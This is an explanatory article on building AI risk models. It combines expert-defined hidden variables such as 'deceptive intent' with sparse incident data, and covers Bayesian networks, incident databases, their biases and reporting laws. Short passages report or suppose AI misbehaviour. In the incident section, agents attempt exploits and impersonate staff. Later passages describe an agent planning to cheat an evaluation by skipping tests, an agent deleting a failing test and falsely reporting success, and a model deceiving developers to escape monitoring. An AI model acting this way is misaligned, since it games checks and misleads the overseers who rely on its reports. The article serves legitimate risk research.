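# Combining expert-defined hidden variables with sparse incident data in AI risk models

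## Bayesian networks, hidden variables and the shortage of data on AI harm

A risk model for AI estimates how often AI systems will cause a given kind of harm and how much different circumstances raise or lower its likelihood. Engineers have long built similar models for nuclear plants and aircraft. AI is harder to model because the record of harm is short and because some of the circumstances that seem to matter most, such as whether a system intends to deceive people or has passed a dangerous level of capability, cannot be observed directly. Modellers therefore ask experts to define these circumstances and guess their effects, then combine the guesses with data from the few recorded incidents. One tool for doing this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with probabilities attached. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos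 and colleagues, 2025) recommends Bayesian networks for harms with several interacting causes.

Computer scientists developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that combined specialists' knowledge with a procedure for answering queries. According to *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data* (2019), it was clear by the end of the 1990s that experts on many subjects could not supply all the knowledge a network needed, or disagreed too much for anyone to trust what they supplied. Researchers turned to learning networks from data, and to make that feasible they assumed complete data, with every variable observed in every case. Both approaches are difficult to apply to AI harm because experts often disagree and the variable of most interest may never be observed.

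### How a network works

Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, defines a Bayesian network by its structure and its conditional probability tables. The structure consists of the variables and the arrows between them, arranged so that following the arrows never leads back to the start. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each variable has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents has a single list of probabilities.

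Heckerman's example is a network for detecting credit-card fraud. An arrow runs from fraud to whether the card was used to buy petrol in the last 24 hours. Three more run from fraud, the cardholder's age and the cardholder's sex to whether it was used to buy jewellery. By omitting an arrow from age to petrol, the modeller asserts that age carries no further information about petrol once we know whether the purchase is fraudulent. Such assertions reduce the number of probabilities needed. With age in three bands, covering every combination of the five variables would take 47 independent numbers, while the network's tables take 18. Heckerman advises drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, since people are usually quite good at naming causes.

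The tables together fix the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every complete combination of states. To get the probability of one combination, take the matching entry from each table and multiply:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In an invented example, a company has logged 20,000 deployments of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on a computer. A person supervised the agent in 10,000 of them, and 10 of those ended in a harmful incident. The agent worked autonomously in the other 10,000, and 50 of those ended in a harmful incident. A Bayesian network for this data has two variables, mode (supervised or autonomous) and harm, with an arrow from mode to harm. In its probability tables, each mode has a probability of 0.5, and harm has a probability of 0.001 under supervision and 0.005 under autonomy.

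The probability that a randomly chosen deployment is both autonomous and harmful is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. The probability that it is both supervised and harmful is 0.0005. If the mode is unknown, the probability of harm is the sum of the two, 0.003. Adding up the joint probabilities over every state of an unobserved variable is called summing out, or marginalising. Updating on the evidence that an incident happened gives a probability of 0.0025 / 0.003, or about 83%, that the deployment was autonomous. This equals the share of incidents that were autonomous, 50 out of 60.

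The example so far requires only counting, not a network. The (invented) experts now add a variable that the company's log does not contain, "deceptive intent", with the states yes and no. They give it a prior of 2% in both modes and draw an arrow from it to harm. Harm now has two parents, so its table needs four rows.

| Mode | Deceptive intent | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | no | 0.00061 |
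| Supervised | yes | 0.02 |
| Autonomous | no | 0.00306 |
| Autonomous | yes | 0.10 |

The experts guessed the two "yes" rows. The modeller then set the two "no" rows so that summing out intent reproduces the recorded rates, a requirement called expectation preservation. For autonomous agents, 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.00306 = 0.005.

If an autonomous agent causes an incident, the probability that it had deceptive intent rises from 2% to (0.02 × 0.10) / 0.005, or 40%. Nobody has observed anything about intent, and the twentyfold rise comes entirely from dividing the experts' estimate of the probability of an incident given deceptive intent (0.10) by the recorded incident rate (0.005).

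### Why add a variable that nobody observes

Even if the smaller network already gives the right rates, a hidden variable can be useful for representing a cause that the records don't separate from other causes. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) gives a medical example in which heart disease and lung disease occur together more often than chance would allow. An unrecorded common cause may alone explain this, or heart disease may also contribute to lung disease. A modeller who leaves out the common cause can only account for the pattern by drawing an arrow between the diseases, which may represent an effect that doesn't exist.

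Another reason is that choosing how to reduce harm requires knowing what causes it. If nothing changes, the recorded rates are enough to predict next year's incidents. But suppose the company is considering supervising all its autonomous agents. If autonomy itself causes the extra harm, incidents in those 10,000 deployments should fall from 50 to about 10. However, customers may give their agents more freedom on harder jobs, and those jobs may go wrong more often with or without supervision. Job difficulty would then be a common cause of autonomy and harm, and supervision would prevent far fewer than 40 incidents.

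Heckerman describes the same problem with an advertisement. If people who saw it buy the product more often, the advertisement may have caused the purchases, or the purchases may have led people to the advertisement. Something else may cause both, or the dataset may have left out people who neither saw the advertisement nor bought the product. Data on those two variables alone fit all four explanations. Adding a hidden variable lets the modeller write down a rival explanation and work out its consequences, but does not show which explanation is right. Using the figures in the table above, removing deceptive intent altogether would cut autonomous incidents from 50 to about 31 per 10,000. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the experts' value of 0.10.

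A hidden variable also lets different kinds of evidence bear on one another. Suppose (still inventing) that the company gives each agent an honesty test before deployment, and that 60% of agents with deceptive intent fail it, against 5% of the others. The test result is an indicator, something observable whose probability depends on a hidden variable. The test involves no harm, and the incident log holds no test results, so without intent in the model the two have nothing to do with each other. With it, a failed test raises the probability of intent from 2% to about 20%, and so raises the probability of harm from an autonomous agent from 0.005 to about 0.022. (This assumes that the test result is related to harm only through intent. An arrow from some other shared cause would change the answer.)

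### Three kinds of unobserved variable

"Unobserved" covers several situations that look identical in a network diagram and call for different remedies.

People measure some variables with error. A mammogram is an imperfect test for breast cancer, and Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2016), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Data in Bayesian Networks*, point out that benign cysts raise its false alarm rate. Doctors can later find out by more accurate means whether the patient has the disease, so the error can be measured, and there are extensive data on it. A similar variable in AI might be the share of harmful requests that get past an automatic filter, which a company can estimate by having people check a sample by hand.

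Other variables could have been recorded, but nobody did so, or whoever did won't share the data. In the main example from Constantinou and colleagues, an investor wants to include economic growth in his model, but the database charges a fee for that data. Instead of paying, he remembers that growth was negative in two of the past ten years and sets the probability of negative growth at 20%. Job difficulty in the agents example is probably this kind of variable, since the company could have logged it.

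Partial records of such a variable can mislead when the reason an entry is missing is related to what is being studied. Heckerman gives the example of a drug study in which an entry may be missing because the patient became too sick to continue. A company that investigates what its agents were doing only after something has gone wrong will have similar gaps, because whether an entry exists will depend on whether something went wrong.

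Other hidden variables are constructs, which exist only by definition. Constantinou and colleagues describe a model of football teams whose data include changes of manager but not whether the new manager is better than the old one. They therefore add "managerial ability" as an expert variable, one for which there is judgment but no data. Nobody could measure its true value without first deciding what ability consists of.

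Whether an agent has deceptive intent is partly a matter of definition. Two laboratories could study the same agent, agree about everything it did, and still disagree about whether it intended to deceive, without either being wrong about a fact. The experts' 2% estimate therefore has no clear meaning until they share a definition. Capability thresholds involve both measurement and definition. A tester can measure, with error, how many tasks of a certain type a system can complete, but the score at which the capability counts as dangerous is a matter of definition. The score also may not isolate one capability. Touzet and colleagues note that performance on a benchmark probably reflects several at once.

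### Where the numbers come from

Touzet and colleagues find that AI lacks a long history to draw on and that near-realistic test environments are intractable. Modellers therefore can't test every step towards a harm in realistic conditions or calculate its frequency from past records, as they ideally would, which leaves them with three imperfect sources.

Experiments and evaluations give the best evidence about causes because the tester controls what varies. However, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that these tests usually cover narrow skills and establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Only incident records count harm that actually happened, but they are few and selectively reported. Experts can give a numerical estimate for anything, including events with no history, which also makes their judgment the hardest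 of the three to check.

In the invented example, the rates 0.001 and 0.005 come from incident records, the failure rates on the honesty test would come from experiments, and all the estimates of how common intent is and how much harm it does come from experts. Even the recorded rates are uncertain, because a count of 10 supervised incidents is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 5 to 18. Each further yes/no parent of harm also doubles the rows in harm's table but adds no incidents from which to estimate them.

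### Two ways to go wrong

Expert guesses can override sound data. Suppose the modeller adds deceptive intent as a hidden variable, uses the experts' rate of 0.10 for autonomous agents that have it, and keeps the recorded 0.005 for those that don't, assuming that 0.005 is the normal rate. The overall rate for autonomous agents becomes 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0069. The model now predicts 69 incidents per 10,000 deployments where the log has 50, without any new evidence about the agents. This counts deception twice because, as Constantinou and colleagues argue, the recorded outcomes already reflect the causes that an expert might think are missing. Any incidents that deceptive agents caused are already among the 50.

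Constantinou and colleagues want to preserve recorded averages only where the data are rich and accurate. An average from ten incidents may not be worth preserving against an expert's opinion.

A model can also reproduce the data exactly while its hidden part is wrong. For example, the four-row table would be wrong if deceptive intent actually had no effect and autonomous agents caused harm at a rate of 0.005 with or without it. Summing out intent in a corrected table would still give 0.005, so both tables predict 50 incidents. But after an incident, the probability of deceptive intent rises to 40% in the original table and stays at 2% in the corrected one. Logging another million deployments in the same way would not help choose between them, because the log doesn't include intent.

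Kwisthout's *Expanding Bayesian networks* describes adding a variable to a network as the reverse of summing one out. If a model of blood types adds the Rhesus factor, it has to split the probability of type A between A-positive and A-negative. The two parts must add up to the original probability, and infinitely many splits do. Background knowledge can narrow the choice. For the Rhesus factor, that knowledge can come from a blood test, but for deceptive intent it comes largely from the people who proposed the variable. Checking that the model preserves the recorded averages does not test their judgement, because the method that Constantinou and colleagues propose preserves those averages whatever the experts say about the variable's effect.

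The arrows in a Bayesian network can be wrong as well as the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit to data will not be enough to validate a network of AI risk, and an example from Heckerman shows why, with far better data than anyone has on AI harm. He analysed complete records on 10,318 high-school seniors in Wisconsin, covering their sex, IQ, family's socioeconomic status, parents' encouragement and plans for college. Without hidden variables, the best structures had an arrow from socioeconomic status straight to IQ, which he found suspicious. He then tried adding a hidden variable, and two of the new structures fitted equally well and much better than any of the earlier ones. In one, the hidden variable (he suggests something like the quality of the parents) is a common cause of status and IQ. In the other, status affects the hidden variable, which affects IQ, so status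 is an indirect cause of IQ. If these two structures start out equally likely, they are still equally likely after all 10,318 records are taken into account.

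## What AI incident datasets record and what they can support

Datasets of AI incidents include only cases in which something went wrong, or nearly did, and somebody wrote about it. They leave out uses of AI that ended well, and nobody knows how many harmful ones they are missing. Heckerman, by contrast, had a complete record for every student in his analysis, including those with no plans for college. Whether incident datasets can fill in any part of a probability table depends on how incidents come to be included.

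### Four public datasets

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, records harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is allegedly involved. Its editors do not define harm strictly. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors review it before adding it. Each entry has a title, a description, a date and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, with the articles attached. In mid-November 2026 the newest entry was number 1828, so the database held roughly 1,800 entries.

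The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects entries for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically from news articles, as described in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Large language models (LLMs) then sort the AI-related events into incidents and hazards. An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to one of these. Another LLM reads three articles per event and fills in the harm type, severity, country, affected groups and other fields. In early October 2026, the OECD reported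 that AIM contained about 18,100 incidents and hazards.

That total does not measure harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 5,312 hazards among 14,530 entries earlier in the year. Some hazards are only warnings, such as the September 2026 entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* for the UN human rights chief's call for regulation and a study that models LLMs as a "cognitive virus". The incidents include attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure by AI-guided Russian drones, where the system did what its users wanted.

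The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared it with the AIID in May 2024, when it had 905 entries and the AIID had 657. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition excludes incidents that stay secret. AIAAIC records the country, sector, technology and purpose, which the AIID did not. The two databases had only six fields in common, and Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge severity from either.

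The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses LLMs to classify AIID reports along five taxonomies, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It adds no new incidents, so an incident that appears in both the tracker and the AIID is a single observation.

### How far to trust the labels

Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Mengesha and colleagues asked several people and an LLM which database entries matched a precisely worded question. For injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 among the people and 0.69 between the people and the LLM. For chatbots the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. The LLM did no worse than the people, but the comparison is rough because each question had three or four raters. The people also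 disagreed with one another a good deal.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.92 between the model Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder, who used a detailed codebook to label 100 incidents. Two models agreed less, at 0.66 to 0.84, on which organisation had deployed the system. Even coders who agree perfectly can be wrong, because they all read the same news reports.

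Incident reports don't always establish what happened. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by hand and assumed the worst case when they couldn't tell whether anyone had been harmed. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, and the coders assumed that this was the wrong choice and that the user suffered significant harm. This is reasonable for building a taxonomy of harms, but a modeller who estimated severity from these labels would be treating some assumptions as observations.

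### Six filters between an incident and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public dataset. One incident that passed all six is AIID entry 1828. In late October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff during evaluations run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety.

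For the activity to enter the AIID, someone had to notice it (detection), recognise it as the work of AI agents rather than human hackers (attribution) and make a record of it that survived (recording). The record had to reach a person willing to report it (disclosure), and in this case Epoch published an account itself. The AIID's editors then had to pick up the account (capture) and decide that it met their definition (scope). A company less interested in AI might have noticed only some odd requests in its server logs. Under the OECD's definitions, attempts that did no harm would count as a hazard, not an incident.

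Mengesha and colleagues give no probabilities for the filters, so the ones below are invented for a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful incidents involving autonomous agents across a whole industry.

| Filter | What has to happen | Probability | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 0.8 | 800 |
| Attribution | They recognise that AI was involved | 0.5 | 400 |
| Recording | They make a record and it survives | 0.8 | 320 |
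| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.1 | 32 |
| Capture | The dataset picks up the report | 0.5 | 16 |
| Scope | The report fits the dataset's definition | 0.75 | 12 |

Multiplying the six gives a capture probability of 0.012, so 12 of the 1,000 incidents become entries. Each figure has to be the probability that an incident passes that filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. The figure in the fourth row, for example, is the share of incidents that companies disclose out of those they have already noticed, attributed and recorded, not out of all AI incidents.

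Only the disclosure probability looks extreme, but the product of all six is tiny. Errors multiply too, so an expert who sets each probability 1.5 times too high gets a capture probability about 11 times too high.

A low capture probability would do little damage to comparisons if it were the same for every incident, but it probably varies. Suppose that a person supervising an agent always notices harm and, 80% of the time, recognises the agent's part in it. With the other filters unchanged, the capture probability for supervised agents is 0.024, twice that for autonomous ones. If supervised and autonomous agents each carry out the same number of tasks, and cause 1,000 and 5,000 incidents respectively, the dataset will contain 24 supervised incidents and 60 autonomous ones. Autonomy would then appear to multiply the risk by 2.5, when it multiplies it by 5.

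Whether an incident enters the dataset can also depend on the hidden variable itself. In the invented company's model, 40% of autonomous incidents involve deceptive intent. If deceptive agents cover their tracks, so that their incidents are half as likely as others to be recorded, that share falls to 25% among recorded incidents, and the dataset understates how common deception is.

### Which incidents get through

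Mengesha and colleagues expect the datasets to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who complain publicly. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where English is not the main language. No single victim can afford a lawsuit, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. Li and colleagues add that a definition based on single events excludes harm that builds up over years, such as the devaluation of human creativity.

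The locations of the recorded incidents fit this expectation. Agarwal and Nene found that 424 of AIAAIC's 905 entries were from the United States and 21 were from India. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times supplied the most articles to the AIID. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from biased reporting and how much from where companies use AI, but it would be surprising if India had only a twentieth as many incidents as the United States.

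A few people make most of the submissions to the AIID. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions by 2026. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent in only one report, while a handful had sent in hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how much time a small group has.

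Companies contribute little to incident records. The AIID's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8% of new incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies' legal disclosures could fill the gap. They merged records from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 separate incidents from 2016 to September 2026 and compared them with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which companies must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 of the incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and afterwards. In half of these, no company involved disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at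 large, such as disinformation. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

This rules out SEC filings as a second list of incidents, although they may still show which risks companies expect to cost them money. The matching also changed the mix of harms. Misuse by malicious actors made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, mainly because many records of misuse don't identify the organisation behind the AI system. A modeller who keeps only entries with a named company will therefore lose most of the fraud and deepfake incidents. Keeping only SEC-registered companies also removes OpenAI, which the study links to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

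Recorded dates can also be much later than the start of the harm. For incidents with both dates available, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after it in a quarter of cases. By then the developer may have replaced the model involved. A single AIID entry, number 1824, covers a Taiwanese romance scam that used voice-changing software and had more than 20,000 alleged victims. The scam began in 2022, prosecutors indicted the scammers in September 2026, and the AIID's latest report on it dates from November.

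### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries in a dataset is the product of three things:

entries = exposure × rate of harm × capture probability

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. If the number of entries rises, any of the three may have risen.

AIID editors added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of 47%, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton 2025, 2026). If the use of AI doubled between those periods and the probability of an incident being recorded stayed the same, the rate of harm per use fell by about 27%. If use didn't change, either the rate rose or the editors and their contributors found a larger share of the incidents.

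The invented company can calculate incident rates because its log includes harmless deployments. Without them, it would know that 50 of its 60 incidents involved autonomous agents, but not that autonomy made incidents more likely. If there had been 50,000 autonomous deployments instead of 10,000, the same 50 incidents would give a rate of 0.001, the same as for supervised agents. Many AIM entries record the system's level of autonomy, so a modeller could work out the share of entries with high autonomy, but AIM doesn't record how often people use such systems without incident.

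In a few fields, researchers can estimate how much a system is used and so convert incident counts into rates. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Using estimates from an industry association and mileage announcements by the operator Waymo, they estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The mileage is less certain than the crash count, but only a large error in it would reverse the finding that the rate fell.

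Mengesha and colleagues also studied conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. OpenAI had published the share of its users who have conversations with signs of suicidal planning and the share of its models' responses that it considered undesirable. Applying these shares to all chatbots, they estimated 2.4 million bad responses in 4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 12 million in 2025. The estimated rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose from 2 to 12.

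Twelve entries against 4 million conversations suggest that only a few in a million such conversations are recorded, though most of them probably led to no injury and nobody would expect a newspaper to cover them. The totals assume that one company's figures also apply to its competitors. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in exposure, the researchers put the probability that use grew while the rate of harm fell at only 59%.

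One argument for comparing two periods is that a stable bias cancels out. If a dataset captures 1% of incidents in both years, the ratio between the years is right even though both counts are far too low. But the capture rate may not be stable. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 13% of companies had disclosed an AI harm in their filings in late 2022, and that 46% had done so two years later. Only 6% of new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Companies seem to have reacted to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, not to their own experience. Journalists and database editors could easily have reacted to it too, which would have changed the share of incidents that datasets capture.

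The OECD partly addresses this by also showing incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen even as the events get more media attention. It adjusts for how much the press covers AI but not for how much people use it.

Incident counts can also fall for reasons other than a drop in risk. In the telecoms company Verizon's data on financial firms, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while the total for the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations send Verizon their data. A modeller who checked forecasts against the large-firm figures would have favoured the wrong model.

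### Correcting for what is missing

The simplest correction is to divide the number of entries by the capture probability. In the industry example, 60 autonomous entries divided by 0.012 gives 5,000 incidents, and 24 supervised entries divided by 0.024 gives 1,000. This works only if the modeller knows each group's capture probability. Using the overall figure of 0.014 (84 entries from 6,000 incidents) for both groups gives about 4,290 and 1,710, which keeps the 2.5 ratio of the raw entries when the true ratio is 5.

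In a Bayesian network, the modeller can correct for unrecorded incidents by adding a variable, "in the dataset", with arrows from harm, mode and deceptive intent. An entry is then evidence that an incident happened and passed the filters for inclusion. But the probabilities for this variable come from experts, so adding it makes the assumption about capture explicit without providing evidence for it. Dividing the number of entries by the capture probability also doesn't help when a harm has no entries, because the result is still zero.

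Capture-recapture tries to estimate the capture probability from the data. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to correct counts of disease. Suppose (inventing again) that the AIID has 60 incidents of some kind, AIM has 100, and 20 are in both. The AIID has found 20% of the incidents in AIM. If it finds 20% of all incidents, there must be 60 / 0.20 = 300. In general:

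estimated total = (number in first list × number in second list) / number in both

The method assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other, that all incidents are about equally easy to find, that no incidents enter or leave the population being counted, and that the researcher can tell when two records describe the same incident. Most of these assumptions hold poorly for AI incident datasets.

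Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AIID and AIM draw on largely the same sources. AIAAIC had also submitted 25 incidents to the AIID by May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene. Shared sources make the overlap between datasets too large and the estimated total too small. Incidents that never reach the press are a worse problem, because neither dataset can include them. Suppose 5,000 incidents occur, journalists cover 300, and each dataset is an independent sample of those 300. The calculation then gives 300, which is the number of incidents covered rather than the number that occurred.

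Failures to match records of the same incident raise the estimate instead. AIM collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be counted as a separate event. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their LLM to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. That is sensible for building a list, but it lowers the measured overlap. If researchers recognised only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, the estimated total would double to 600. Because one error lowers the estimate and another raises it, it isn't safe to treat the result even as a lower bound.

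The economist Charles Manski proposed starting instead with bounds that require no assumptions about the missing data. Suppose the invented company doesn't know how 100 of its 10,000 autonomous deployments ended, and that 50 of the others caused harm. The harm rate is then between 0.005, if none of the 100 caused harm, and 0.015, if all of them did. Estimated rates of rare events are sensitive to such gaps, so missing 1% of the outcomes here makes the upper bound three times the lower one.

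Such bounds are nearly useless by themselves for public datasets. In the industry example, 60 of the 84 entries involve autonomous agents, but 5,916 incidents are missing from the dataset. The true share involving autonomous agents could therefore be anywhere from 1% (60 of 6,000) to 99.6% (5,976 of 6,000). If the dataset captured 90% of incidents, the bounds would be only ten percentage points apart.

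The modeller can narrow them by assuming only that autonomous incidents are no more likely than supervised ones to become entries, which is plausible if supervisors notice more. Since the two groups have equal exposure, even these poor data then imply that autonomous agents cause harm at least 60 / 24 = 2.5 times as often, which is consistent with the true figure of 5. Anyone who rejects this result has to explain why incidents would be easier to discover when nobody is watching. For AI incidents, an argument of this kind is usually more defensible than a guessed capture probability, though the guess can still serve as a check.

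### What mandatory reporting adds

Mengesha and colleagues summarise the rules for reporting AI incidents as they stood in May 2026. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models classified as posing a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. No rule requires these bodies to combine or publish the reports. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which harm has occurred, so near misses don't count.

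California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. They apply to a handful of companies developing the most advanced models and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires companies to make their incident reports public. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), companies have had 15 days to report an incident in California since January 2026, and will have 72 hours in New York from January 2027.

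Under SB 53, Californian companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Such reports would be closer to a record of deceptive intent than anything in the four public datasets, but there would be few of them and outsiders would not see individual reports.

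Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors compared a company's reports with its internal records, they could estimate what share of recorded incidents it discloses, which is currently guesswork.

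A duty to report mainly affects disclosure and capture. In the hypothetical table of filters, setting both to 1 raises the number of entries from 12 to 240 per 1,000 incidents. The other 760 are still missing because nobody notices them, connects them with AI or keeps a record, or because they fall outside the definition. Incident reports also don't show exposure. American crash reports are mandatory and public, but Mengesha and colleagues still had to piece together the mileage from other sources.

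Incident reports may also contain little information about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need logs of what an agent did, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working), documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. Public datasets usually lack these. In one case they cite, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. In a 2025 draft of its code of practice for general-purpose models, the EU asked companies to report the "chain of events" and analyse root causes, but it had not described how to do the analysis or what information to use. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep the logs and give investigators access on request.

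### Which variables the data can inform

The table below covers the four public datasets. In it, an estimate is a figure with a defensible margin of error, a bound is a limit on the true figure, and an example shows only that something can happen.

| Variable in a risk model | What the data support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Examples | They show which harms have occurred. The mix of types reflects press coverage, and slow or diffuse harm is largely missing. |
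| Severity | A lower bound on the worst case | The worst well-documented incident shows how bad harm can get. An average would mislead, because dramatic incidents are more likely to become entries. |
| Frequency | A lower bound on the number of incidents, after removing duplicates and hazards | A rate also requires exposure. An estimate is possible where there is mandatory reporting and someone measures use, as with autonomous vehicles. |
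| Cause | Examples | Articles can often separate misuse from malfunction. Finding out why a system malfunctioned usually requires logs. |
| System capability | Examples | An incident shows that some system could do a thing, but the entry may not identify the model, and failed attempts rarely appear. |
| Intent of the AI system | Nothing | News reports describe behaviour, and the same behaviour can result from deception, error or instructions. The intent of human users is sometimes on record. |

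## Defining and measuring deceptive intent and capability thresholds

To estimate an AI system's intent, a modeller needs evidence that incident reports lack, such as tests, logs and reruns of the same task. Before choosing that evidence, the modeller has to define the "yes" and "no" states of the intent variable.

The states of a variable such as deceptive intent should be defined precisely enough that two fully informed judges would agree on which one an agent is in. These judges would have complete logs, could inspect the system's internals and could rerun any task as often as they liked. Decision analysts call this requirement the clarity test. "The agent is untrustworthy" fails the test, but "the agent gives its user a false account of its work in more than 1% of reruns" passes once the experts have settled what counts as a false account.

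The variable also needs at least one indicator that is more likely in one state than the other, such as the invented company's honesty test. Otherwise, no observation could move the estimate from the experts' prior of 2%.

### A disposition, a goal or a pattern

Experts may use "deceptive intent" to mean a model's stable disposition to deceive. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and focuses on a model's propensity to subvert its developers. A model could have this propensity without having acted on it. Apollo therefore wants developers to show both that strong evaluations find no such propensity and that the model never attempted subversion when deployed internally.

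A disposition belongs to a model, not to a single deployment, so the arithmetic of the invented example changes if all 10,000 autonomous deployments used copies of one model. Either all of them had deceptive intent or none did, and the 2% is the probability that all of them did. A deceptive model would have caused about 1,000 incidents at the experts' rate of 0.10, and a non-deceptive model would have caused about 31 at its rate of 0.00306. The weighted average is still 50, as expectation preservation requires, but neither count matches the 50 incidents in the log. The log practically rules out a deceptive model of this kind, so the modeller should put the rate for a non-deceptive model back to about 0.005.

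The experts could reply that the model deceives only in rare circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats pervasive and context-dependent misalignment separately for this sort of reason, and rates unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment as very unlikely. But a disposition that appears only in certain contexts fails the clarity test unless the experts list those contexts.

Experts may instead mean a goal that an agent has in one episode. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives definitions of this kind that refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting as it did, so that it would have been willing to act differently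 if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent deceives another if it intentionally influences the other's decision and the other holds a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share.

Their example is a game between a defender and an opponent. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and the opponent wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to hold its ground if strong and retreat if weak. The opponent can't see the defender's strength and attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender therefore gains 1 by retreating and 2 by bluffing, which means holding its ground. The test for intent is what a weak defender would do if the opponent were never going to attack. It would retreat and gain 3, so its only reason for bluffing was to prevent the attack.

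The same check would work on an AI agent that deletes a failing software test and reports success. The judge reruns the task with a guarantee that the user will accept the work whatever the report says. If the agent now mentions the deletion, it omitted this the first time to get the work accepted. If it still claims success, the false report may just be an error. Sahbane and colleagues applied their definitions only to two small games, in which a program could check every possible setting. They expect checking every setting to become intractable for larger problems.

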